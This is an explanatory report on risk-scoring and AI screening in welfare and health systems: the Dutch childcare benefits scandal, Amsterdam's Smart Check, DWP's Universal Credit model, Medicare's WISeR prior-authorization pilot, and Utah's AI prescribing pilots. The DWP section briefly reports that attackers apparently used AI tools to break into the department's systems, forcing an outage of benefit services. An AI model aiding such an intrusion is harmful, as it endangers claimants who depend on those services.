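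From April 2013 to November 2019, the authority's benefits division ran a risk model every month, shortly before payments went out. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. The developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and the model gave a new application a higher score the more it resembled the incorrect ones. The model used several dozen weighted risk factors, and part of the model adjusted itself as new results came in. Low-scoring applications were approved automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to officials, who could not see why the score was high.

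One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Because the answer changed the score, the government's claim to Amnesty that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor is unconvincing. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A later analysis found that an indicator combining age and citizen service number also had a discriminatory effect.

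The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reported in *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?* that the model selected benefit recipients of foreign origin 8.39 times as often as those of Dutch origin in 2014, and 5.74 times as often in 2018.

Other checks that didn't use the model had similar gaps. A crude rule that sent large benefit claims to staff selected people of foreign origin 5.60 times as often in 2014. The figure was 16.10 for a programme in which officials investigated nurseries and childminding agencies for organised fraud. Removing the citizenship question would therefore probably have narrowed the gap without closing it. Officials also singled out foreigners by hand. Amnesty International describes how a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led them to investigate all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

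### From a flag to a debt

The model was decision support, because an official always decided whether to change the benefit. The official normally asked the parents in writing for proof, such as contracts and payment records. If they didn't reply or their reply was incomplete, the office was legally required to send a reminder, and it could stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed.

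In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits agency later sampled 600 childcare files that the model had selected and checked how its staff had handled them. Officials had sent 448 letters asking for information and got no complete answer to 221 of them, but they sent only 71 reminders. In some work processes, the office stopped the benefit in the letter that was supposed to be the reminder.

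Sources disagree about whether payments continued during the review. Amnesty International, relying on the data protection authority, reports that selection immediately suspended payments. The agency's study reports that this happened only with new applications, and that families already receiving the benefit kept getting the old amount until an official had finished the review.

Under the rules, parents could then lose the whole benefit, including everything they had already received, over a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of their own share of the cost. If the authority had labelled them as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without investigating, and they could no longer repay in instalments. Officials gave the fraudster label to 3,085 of about 26,000 childcare applications the model had selected, or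 12%. According to Amnesty International, the authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its new detection methods, which gave it a reason to be harsh whether or not an accusation was true.

Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Relatively few people objected, with 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals over nearly 93,000 childcare and rent benefit applications that the model had selected. In the agency's sample of childcare files, 46 of the 67 parents who objected or asked for a revision succeeded. The sample deliberately included many severe cases, so this isn't an overall error rate, but it suggests that many parents who didn't challenge the decision would have won.

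The families' debts led to evictions, illness and divorces. The National Ombudsman reported on the harsh treatment of 232 families in 2017, and the scandal became national news the following year. A parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. A second inquiry also blamed members of parliament and the press for stirring up fear of fraud, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

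### How many families, and how much of it was the model

About 69,000 people applied for compensation. The government recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims and pays each at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026).

The true number of victims may be much lower. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that this delayed help for the real victims. The ministry didn't expressly deny the figure, but said nobody could know without reassessing every file. It won't ask for the money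 back. If NRC is right, the state paid at least €600 million to people it hadn't wronged, and the scandal harmed about 23,000 families.

The model accounts for only part of this, although people often describe it all as the work of a racist algorithm. The model selected more than 80,000 people for checks across the two benefits, and only about 5,500 of them, or 7%, were recognised victims when the agency counted. Most victims must have come to officials' attention another way. Officials also appear to have treated the model's cases no more harshly than others. The agency compared 1,200 files from the model with 1,200 from other checks and found similar handling throughout, though officials phoned the people the model had picked somewhat more often.

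This comparison calls for some caution because the agency's own staff read the files, though two outside professors supervised the design. The comparison group for rent benefit was also unsuitable, and the researchers didn't examine whether the model had been right to select anyone. Still, the finding fits the rest of the evidence. The model, which included a citizenship question, helped determine who came under scrutiny. The consequences depended on the strict rules in force until the end of 2019, under which a parent selected by an official could also lose the entire benefit over the same missing signature.

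The harsh rules also make the model's accuracy hard to judge. Officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the applications it selected, but if a missing signature counted as an incorrect application, the model could reach that rate by finding missing signatures rather than families who had claimed too much. Its developers had trained it on earlier judgements of this kind, and new results fed into later scores, so there was probably a feedback loop.

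Officials created a second loop by hand. After a check, they could mark someone for special treatment, which sent every later change that person reported to manual review. They applied this mark in 39% of the model's childcare files, compared with 31% in the comparison group.

The agency shut the model down permanently in July 2020, but the benefits system still produces debts without it. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026) reports 576,000 large repayment demands in 2024, mostly because the system pays people in advance based on incomes that then change. The government plans to replace childcare benefit with direct payments to nurseries, which would spare parents these debts. Meanwhile, the agency has been testing a new selection model for rent benefit because its staff can't read every application.

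### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own risk model, Smart Check, in 2019, when the national scandal was already in the news. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate. By its own figures, more than half of its investigations found nothing wrong. An investigator can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced.

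Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by three news organisations, describes how Amsterdam built a model to score welfare applications. Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each fact adds to the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

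According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would decide. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias, and on paper its process was far better than the one Dutch parents had faced.

The first tests still went badly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* published results for the original model, which look quite different depending on how one measures fairness:

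| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to foreigners by the first three measures but unfair to the Dutch by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

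The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that the same share of each group would be investigated needlessly. This was a reasonable choice, but it would still have left honest non-Dutch applicants more likely to be investigated than honest Dutch ones. The figures imply that past caseworkers considered 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data worth investigating. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, those people would have made up 28% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 37% of the non-Dutch ones. As long as the true rates differ between groups, no model that makes mistakes can equalise all of these measures.

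To correct the model, the developers changed how much weight each past case had in training. They gave less weight to cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made errors and more to cases in which such people had done nothing wrong, and did the opposite for people with Western nationalities. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged the two groups about equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city had also tested the caseworkers, which few offices do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

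In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates told the city to stop, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead and ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreigners. Lighthouse Reports also found that it was biased against parents, a group the city hadn't tested, and that the earlier correction had made this worse. With so few applications, some of these differences may be due to chance. But the model also sent more people to investigators than before, and it was hardly any better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

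Lighthouse Reports convincingly explains the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A cut-off that suited the training data was therefore much too low for ordinary applicants, and the developers could have fixed this by raising the cut-off. Nobody has explained the reversed bias, which is harder to account for.

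Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He said later that he would have struggled to justify an algorithm with such a large bias. His staff had wanted another year. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city had hoped it would save €2.4 million a year.

Stopping was the right decision on the evidence, because the model failed at its main task and people were already being investigated because it had flagged them. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose own bias it had just measured, and a promised report on that bias has been delayed several times. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Estonia does something close to this with family benefits.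 In the Netherlands, an estimated 11% of households entitled to rent benefit don't claim it, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen.

### Selecting Universal Credit claims for review

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low pay. In November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model to choose which claims its staff should review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department argues that these reviews have already saved £1.7 billion, that a model can help find incorrect payments, and that a member of staff will always make the decision.

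The UK's Department for Work and Pensions overpaid £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024–25, or 3.3% of its benefit spending, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. Officials caused £1 billion of the overpayments and also underpaid people by £1.2 billion. The committee, which examines public spending for the House of Commons, complained that the department had concentrated on claimants' errors and neglected its own.

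The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of the reviews identify a payment error, so about four in five people go through a review without an error being found. This figure covers reviews in general and doesn't measure the new model's performance. It may even be the best argument for trying a model, because staff need about 4,800 reviews to find 1,000 errors at a 21% success rate, but only about 2,900 at the 34% that the Dutch VAT model achieved.

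Claimants would benefit only if the department then carried out fewer reviews, and it is under pressure to carry out more. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* sets out a government plan to save £14.6 billion over five years by tackling fraud, error and debt, with 2,000 more anti-fraud specialists in jobcentres. Under the same plan, banks will flag accounts when a claimant appears to have too much in savings or to have been abroad too long. The department says that "a flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing." The same caveat would have applied to the Dutch model. The effect on British claimants will depend on whether they are still paid during a review and what happens if they can't find a document in time.

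The Lab also found that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the new model does the same, because the department keeps some of its criteria secret so that fraudsters can't learn the warning signs and avoid them. This is a fair concern, and German law lets tax offices keep their risk filters secret for a similar reason.

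But without helping anyone cheat, the department could publish how many claims the model flags, how many of those flags are correct, and how often it wrongly flags people in different groups. It could also review a random sample of claims and publish the results alongside the model's. Amsterdam went further and released several versions of its model, which allowed outsiders to find the problem with parents. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said it would consider alternatives if the model didn't perform as expected, but nobody outside the department will be able to judge its performance without published error rates.

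### The cyberattack of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, the department detected an attempt to break into its systems and took its online services down as a precaution. These included Universal Credit and personal independence payment, a disability benefit, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack*. Four days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the attackers appeared to have used AI tools. HotNews' *Atacul cibernetic asupra sistemului de asistență socială din Marea Britanie* reports that he based this on the speed and nature of the activity. The government hasn't named the tools or the attackers, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

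Regular payments went out as normal, which spared the country a disaster. The department makes about 2.5 million payments a day, worth some £1.3 billion, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. Working out one day's payments by hand, at ten minutes each, would have taken almost 60,000 people working a seven-hour day. No benefit office keeps that many people in reserve, so an office that has automated its payments can't realistically go back to calculating them by hand.

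During the outage, people who had just lost a job or some of their earnings couldn't claim or report the change online. They had to phone or go to a jobcentre, and the helplines were closed at the weekend, as usual. If even 1% of a day's payments had led to a ten-minute call, the department would have needed about 600 people to answer them. It put extra staff on the phones and asked everyone without an urgent problem to wait.

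The Universal Credit platform came back on 2 December, and the state pension and child maintenance services followed later that week. New claimants still had to prove their identity by phone or in person. DWP promised to backdate delayed claims where appropriate. It also promised not to penalise anyone who had missed an appointment or failed to update their details because of the attack, though penalties it had already processed would stand. It had found no evidence that the attackers took personal data, but it was still investigating.

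Backdated payments come too late to help much with this week's rent. The missing updates could also cause trouble for months. If the department paid people using out-of-date information, it overpaid some of them through no fault of their own, and a model that looks for incorrect payments may well flag them. Reviewers will need to know which claims the outage affected, or they could mistake its effects for signs of fraud.

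## Medicare's AI screening of treatment requests

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Members can join a private plan, known as Medicare Advantage, or stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each treatment. About 33 million people were in traditional Medicare in 2024.

Private plans often require prior authorization, which means the insurer pays only for treatment it has approved in advance. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million of these decisions in 2024, almost two for every member, according to AcademyHealth (2026), a health research organisation. In traditional Medicare, doctors mostly treated patients first and billed afterwards. Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements* reports that less than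 1% of the program's 2023 spending on doctors' and outpatient services required prior authorization.

On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It covers 13 kinds of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, including steroid injections into the spine, nerve stimulator implants and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. In each state, a private technology company uses AI to help screen requests for these treatments. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that about 207,500 people in the six states had at least one of the targeted treatments in 2024.

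### From a request to a refusal

Suppose a clinic in Texas wants to give a retired bus driver a steroid injection for severe back pain. The clinic sends his notes, scans and treatment history to Cohere Health, the contractor for Texas, by online portal, fax or post. Cohere checks that he is in traditional Medicare and that the injection is on the list, then compares his file with Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) tells contractors to use both "enhanced technology" and clinicians for this comparison. Contractors normally have three days to decide, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.

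If the file meets the rules, Cohere approves the injection, and the approval is valid for 120 days. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible. A clinician with relevant expertise has to review each refusal before the contractor issues it. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, the contractor for Oklahoma, said in Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* that the company's computers can approve requests but can never refuse them.

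The AI can therefore approve a request on its own, but a person always makes the decision to refuse one, with the AI's advice. This division is sensible because a wrong refusal can leave someone in pain, while a wrong approval costs Medicare some money.

The software can still influence refusals, because it determines which files reach a clinician. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* goes further and describes the AI as issuing initial decisions, which a clinician must sign before they become formal refusals. Clinicians may therefore defer to the software's decision, a tendency known as automation bias. Friese and CMS declined to disclose how Humata's algorithm works, so outsiders can't tell which facts stop it from approving a request.

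If Cohere refuses the injection, the clinic can add documents and resubmit the request as often as it likes. It can also ask to discuss the case with a clinician who knows the specialty. A formal appeal is harder to get. Patients and doctors can appeal only a denied claim, so the clinic would first have to give the bus driver the injection, bill Medicare, and be denied payment. Before treating him, it must warn him in writing that Medicare will probably not pay, and he may owe the money if the appeal fails. If he can't take that risk, his only realistic option is for the clinic to resubmit.

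The clinic may also skip the request. Medicare then holds the bill while the contractor reviews it, and the clinic has 45 days to send the medical records. CMS also planned to exempt clinics from July 2026 if they had made at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. This would leave reviewers more time for the other clinics.

### How contractors earn money

The official payment rate is 25% of the spending that a refusal averts. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* had earlier reported a share of up to 20%. CMS changed its payment method in December 2025, which may explain the difference. For a refused request, the formula is:

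payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is roughly the average amount Medicare has recently paid for a visit that included the treatment. The discount is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the contractor shouldn't get credit for those savings. The quality multiplier depends on a score that includes the accuracy and timeliness of the contractor's decisions.

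KFF puts the average cost of a nerve stimulator procedure at $17,200 in 2024. With that as the benchmark and an assumed discount of 10%, one refusal pays the following:

| Contractor's quality score | Quality multiplier | Payment for one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 85% or higher | 100% | $3,870 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $3,677 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $3,483 |

Contractors earn nothing for approving a request. The quality penalty is also small enough that a contractor could make up for it by refusing more requests. A contractor with the highest quality score would earn $3.87 million from 1,000 refusals, while one with the lowest score would earn about $3.90 million from 1,120.

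CMS has other safeguards. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that contractors receive no payment, or have to return it, if the clinic wins on resubmission or appeal. They are paid at most once per patient for a given treatment and must cover the cost of handling every resubmission. CMS can also withhold their pay or remove them from the pilot. It argues that these rules encourage contractors to decide correctly the first time.

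These rules work best when the clinic persists. If it gives up after a wrong refusal, the contractor earns the same amount as for a correct one, unless CMS audits the case and lowers the contractor's quality score. How much contractors gain financially from wrong refusals therefore depends heavily on how many clinics give up, and busy clinics may well give up.

Before the pilot had produced results, Medicare's own actuary, whose office estimates the cost of its programmes, warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible" and that patients could suffer, according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot. CMS later had to release records that included the actuary's estimates, as a list from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, shows.

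Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each treatment, so some will provide treatments that patients don't need. An outside reviewer can be a useful check, but the reviewer doesn't have to earn more by refusing treatments. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, CMS already covers the review costs of the regional contractors that process ordinary Medicare claims. CMS could pay the technology companies the same way and still use their software.

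### The first three months

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes the first 1,000 pages or so, which EFF published in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced another 800 in October. The second batch included letters in which CMS complained to four of its six contractors:

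| State | Contractor | CMS's complaint in February or March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Arizona | Zyter | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of refusals raised questions |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Its online portal was still not working a month after the original deadline |

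Genzeon took full responsibility and replied that it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start, since it had joined about a month after the others. It said the faults were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. Hanson points out that the letters don't show whether anyone lost treatment they needed.

Most of these failures had little to do with AI. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it, despite warnings from doctors and a contractor that this was too soon. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. According to EFF, the company planned to approve every request automatically until the full version was ready.

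Doctors in Ohio still reported long delays in March. One had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that a clinic needs to bill for an approved treatment. Medicare's own claims system creates these numbers in batches, which should take a day to a day and a half. If Innovaccer was still approving every request then, patients were waiting weeks for approvals they were certain to get.

Elsewhere, one request went unanswered for 83 days. Washington state's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April and found that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had previously received within about two weeks. Hanson reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published the survey. Hospitals have an interest in showing that the pilot is a burden, but CMS's own complaints make such delays believable.

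Refusals are harder to interpret. Two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. About eight full-time clinicians could have reviewed that many requests in three months, spending ten minutes on each, so the contractors could easily have paid for a proper check. CMS could ask the contractors to report how long their clinicians spend on each file.

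In Texas, officials and company representatives estimated that contractors approved 62% of requests on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, which cites the Washington Post. Cohere says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to deny care. That can be true even with a low approval rate, because clinicians may refuse requests the software doesn't approve.

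The other 38% aren't necessarily mistakes. Some clinics will have left out a document, and CMS chose these treatments because it suspected doctors overuse them. Some requests may also be approved when resubmitted, so the share of patients who eventually get approval may be higher than 62%. CMS already audits decisions to calculate the quality scores. It could settle much of the argument by publishing how many of each contractor's refusals were wrong.

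Patients can face long delays even when their treatment is eventually approved. Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington, had severe back pain and couldn't walk at the start of 2026. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Virtix took three weeks to refuse his steroid injection and that approval took another four weeks. Under the payment rules, Virtix should have earned nothing from the refusal, but Edgerly still waited seven weeks.

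### Fewer treatments

The best evidence on the pilot's effects comes from a research letter that Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published in the medical journal JAMA on 26 October 2026. The study, described in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), drew on more than 310 million patient records from about 2,200 hospitals and 49,300 clinics. Neprash and Barnett counted how often traditional Medicare patients in each state received the targeted treatments each month, and compared 2024 and 2025 with the first six months of 2026.

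They used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in the pilot states with the change everywhere else:

effect = change in the six pilot states − change in the other states

For example, if injections fell by 130 a month in the average pilot state and by 20 elsewhere, the method would attribute a fall of 110 to the pilot. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a bad flu season. It relies on the assumption that, without the pilot, the two groups of states would have changed by the same amount.

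| Treatments | Monthly change due to the pilot | Relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −109.6 | −15.0% |
| Other targeted treatments | −56.3 | −19.5% |

If these are averages per state, the records contain about 6,000 fewer treatments over the six months. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, the researchers found no significant change in services that didn't need approval. This makes it less likely that patients in the pilot states were simply seeing doctors less often.

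The result for injections is probably more reliable than the result for the other treatments, which include skin substitutes. Medicare cut its prices for skin substitutes nationwide on the day the pilot began. Some pilot states had used these products much more than others, with spending per member in 2024 ranging from $143 in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma. If clinics stopped offering skin substitutes because of the lower price, use would have fallen more in states such as Oklahoma even without the pilot. Comparing these states with states outside the pilot wouldn't completely remove this effect.

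Some of the missing treatments may also have been delayed rather than cancelled. If every patient had to wait one extra month, treatments due in June would have moved into July, reducing the total for the first six months by about 17%, close to the fall the study found. The true average delay may have been much shorter, and many patients surely did go without treatment. Monthly figures for the second half of 2026 would help show how many treatments were only delayed, because these should start to reappear once contractors clear their backlogs.

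Neprash acknowledged that the study doesn't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The 15% fall would be beneficial if those injections wouldn't have helped, since every injection carries some risk, but harmful if patients stayed in pain as a result. To find out, researchers would need to track patients' pain, use of painkillers and any later surgery.

The study also measures the pilot as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of AI. The other states had neither the new approval requirement nor the AI screening. To test the software fairly, the study would need a third group where people reviewed requests without it. Ohio might partly substitute for that group. If injections also fell there while Innovaccer was approving everything, the paperwork must have been enough to reduce treatment.

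Paperwork can put patients off. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had for several years driven two and a half hours each quarter for a spinal injection. In February his clinic unexpectedly told him he needed approval, and he had to come back about a month later. The two trips took ten hours of driving. The clinic then wanted him to return a third time to fill in a form about how he felt. He hadn't gone by June, when CBS News reported his story in *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. Prior authorization could have caused all of these problems without AI.

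AI could shorten the wait for approval if it approved straightforward requests within minutes, as CMS intends. The risk is that cheap screening makes it practical to require approval for many more treatments. An internal planning document from June 2025 discussed adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, according to EFF. Delays to these services would be much more dangerous than delays to most treatments on the current list.

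### Skin substitutes and the case for the pilot

CMS has good reason to look for waste. It has cited an estimate that about a quarter of all US health spending is wasted. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) gives a narrower figure of $5.8 billion in Medicare spending on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary procedures can also cause pain, bleeding and infections. The pilot excludes emergencies and treatments that would be dangerous to delay. It also doesn't change what Medicare covers, so contractors who apply the rules correctly refuse only treatments that Medicare was never supposed to pay for.

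Traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, or 83% of its spending on all the treatments in the pilot. The government's inspector general had reported unusual billing and several cases of fraud. A reviewer who asked for evidence of a wound before Medicare paid could plausibly have stopped some of this billing.

But KFF found that price explains most of the increase. The number of members treated per thousand rose by 84% between 2019 and 2024, while the average price per treatment rose by 820%, from $2,300 to $21,200. Medicare based its payments largely on the prices manufacturers reported, and a contractor that approves or refuses treatments cannot control those prices.

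Separately from the pilot, CMS has paid a fixed $127.28 per square centimetre for most skin substitutes since 1 January 2026, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects this to cut spending on them by nearly 90%, or about $9 billion at 2024 levels. The fixed rate involves no AI and applies in all 50 states. The pilot includes skin substitutes only where Medicare has a local coverage rule for them, so contractors in some pilot states don't screen them.

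The other treatments in the pilot cost traditional Medicare about $2 billion nationwide in 2024. If the six states account for a fifth of this, as they do for patients, a fall of 15 to 20% would save roughly $60 million to $80 million a year before CMS pays the contractors. Some of these savings may come from patients going without treatments they needed. Spending on these treatments had grown by only 6.6% in five years, more slowly than spending on outpatient care as a whole. CMS therefore has a strong argument for controlling the cost of skin substitutes but little reason to require approval for back injections.

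### Attempts in Congress to end the pilot

Members of both parties have tried to stop the pilot. The House Appropriations Committee, which drafts spending bills, voted in September 2025 to ban funding for it, but Congress left the ban out of the law it passed the following February.

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress for review before it took effect. It also concluded that the document launching the pilot effectively transferred authority over some Medicare payment decisions to the companies. That conclusion fits poorly with the official description of AI as a tool that supports reviewers, although the companies' clinicians must still approve each refusal.

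The House committee voted for a ban again on 9 June. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up Democratic senator Ron Wyden's resolution to repeal the pilot. The spending bill containing the committee's ban then stalled, and Congress passed a temporary funding law that let the pilot continue.

The pilot was still running in early December 2026. The temporary law expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to add a ban to a spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. The House committee's version would prohibit any similar programme in traditional Medicare, so it would end both the new approval requirement and the use of AI to screen requests. A narrower law could let CMS continue screening if it stops paying contractors for refusals and publishes how many refusals were wrong.

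## Utah's staged handover of prescriptions to AI

On 5 October 2026 the New York start-up Nolla Health began offering adults in Utah acne prescriptions written by its AI. Doctors approve every prescription at first. If the early results are good enough, the state will let the company loosen this review in stages, until doctors read only a sample. Medicare's contractors, by contrast, could let software approve requests on its own from the first day.

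### Acne prescriptions from an app

The app costs $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Patients scan their face and fill in their medical history. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, uses the score and the patient's health details to pick one of eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It can't prescribe pills. Some facts, including pregnancy, severe acne and being under 18, are "hard stops" that require the app to turn patients away or pass them to a doctor.

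For the first 100 patients, two doctors must approve each prescription before it goes out, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The app sends the next 400 patients' prescriptions itself, and doctors review them all afterwards, once a week. From then on, doctors check a sample. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* described these checks as weekly, but the *Frequently Asked Questions* specifies at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

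To move to the next stage, the app must reach 100 patients, agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agreement. If there is a severe reaction or critical failure, Nolla must report it within 24 hours, and doctors go back to approving every prescription in advance.

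### How Utah sets its rules aside

Utah normally lets only doctors and certain other licensed clinicians prescribe. A 2024 law created the state's AI policy office and allowed it to sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", which the Utah Code defines as agreements that let a company use AI despite a law or rule that might prevent it. The agency that regulates the field must also sign. For prescriptions, that is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can grant two one-year extensions or end the agreement at any time.

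Utah promises only that it won't enforce certain licensing rules against one company for one service, and it can't waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that, technically, neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend partly on the FDA continuing to hold back.

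### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah first used this route for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The state signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service was running by January 2026. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported a price of $4 per renewal and 190 eligible medicines.

A patient who has run out of blood pressure tablets proves her identity and photographs the old bottle. Doctronic checks the label against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. Its AI then asks whether the tablets are working and checks for side effects, allergies, recent illnesses, blood tests and other medicines. If everything fits the medical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it hands the case to a doctor. The patient or her pharmacist can ask for a doctor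 at any point.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also sets out three stages for this pilot. Doctors were to approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, review them afterwards for the next 1,000, and then check 5 to 10% each month. The office later tightened the first stage, so each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to the second.

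After five months, Doctronic's AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, before approving the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, the AI therefore recommended about 65 renewals that doctors would have held back and made about 87 referrals that they thought unnecessary.

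The state also reported that at least one doctor accepted 97% of all recommended renewals. This figure is higher because Doctronic sent the disputed renewals to a second doctor, who usually sided with the AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This gives the AI two chances to pass, though a second doctor might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first one accepted. Under Nolla's 95% rule, a company would fail with 91% and pass with 97%.

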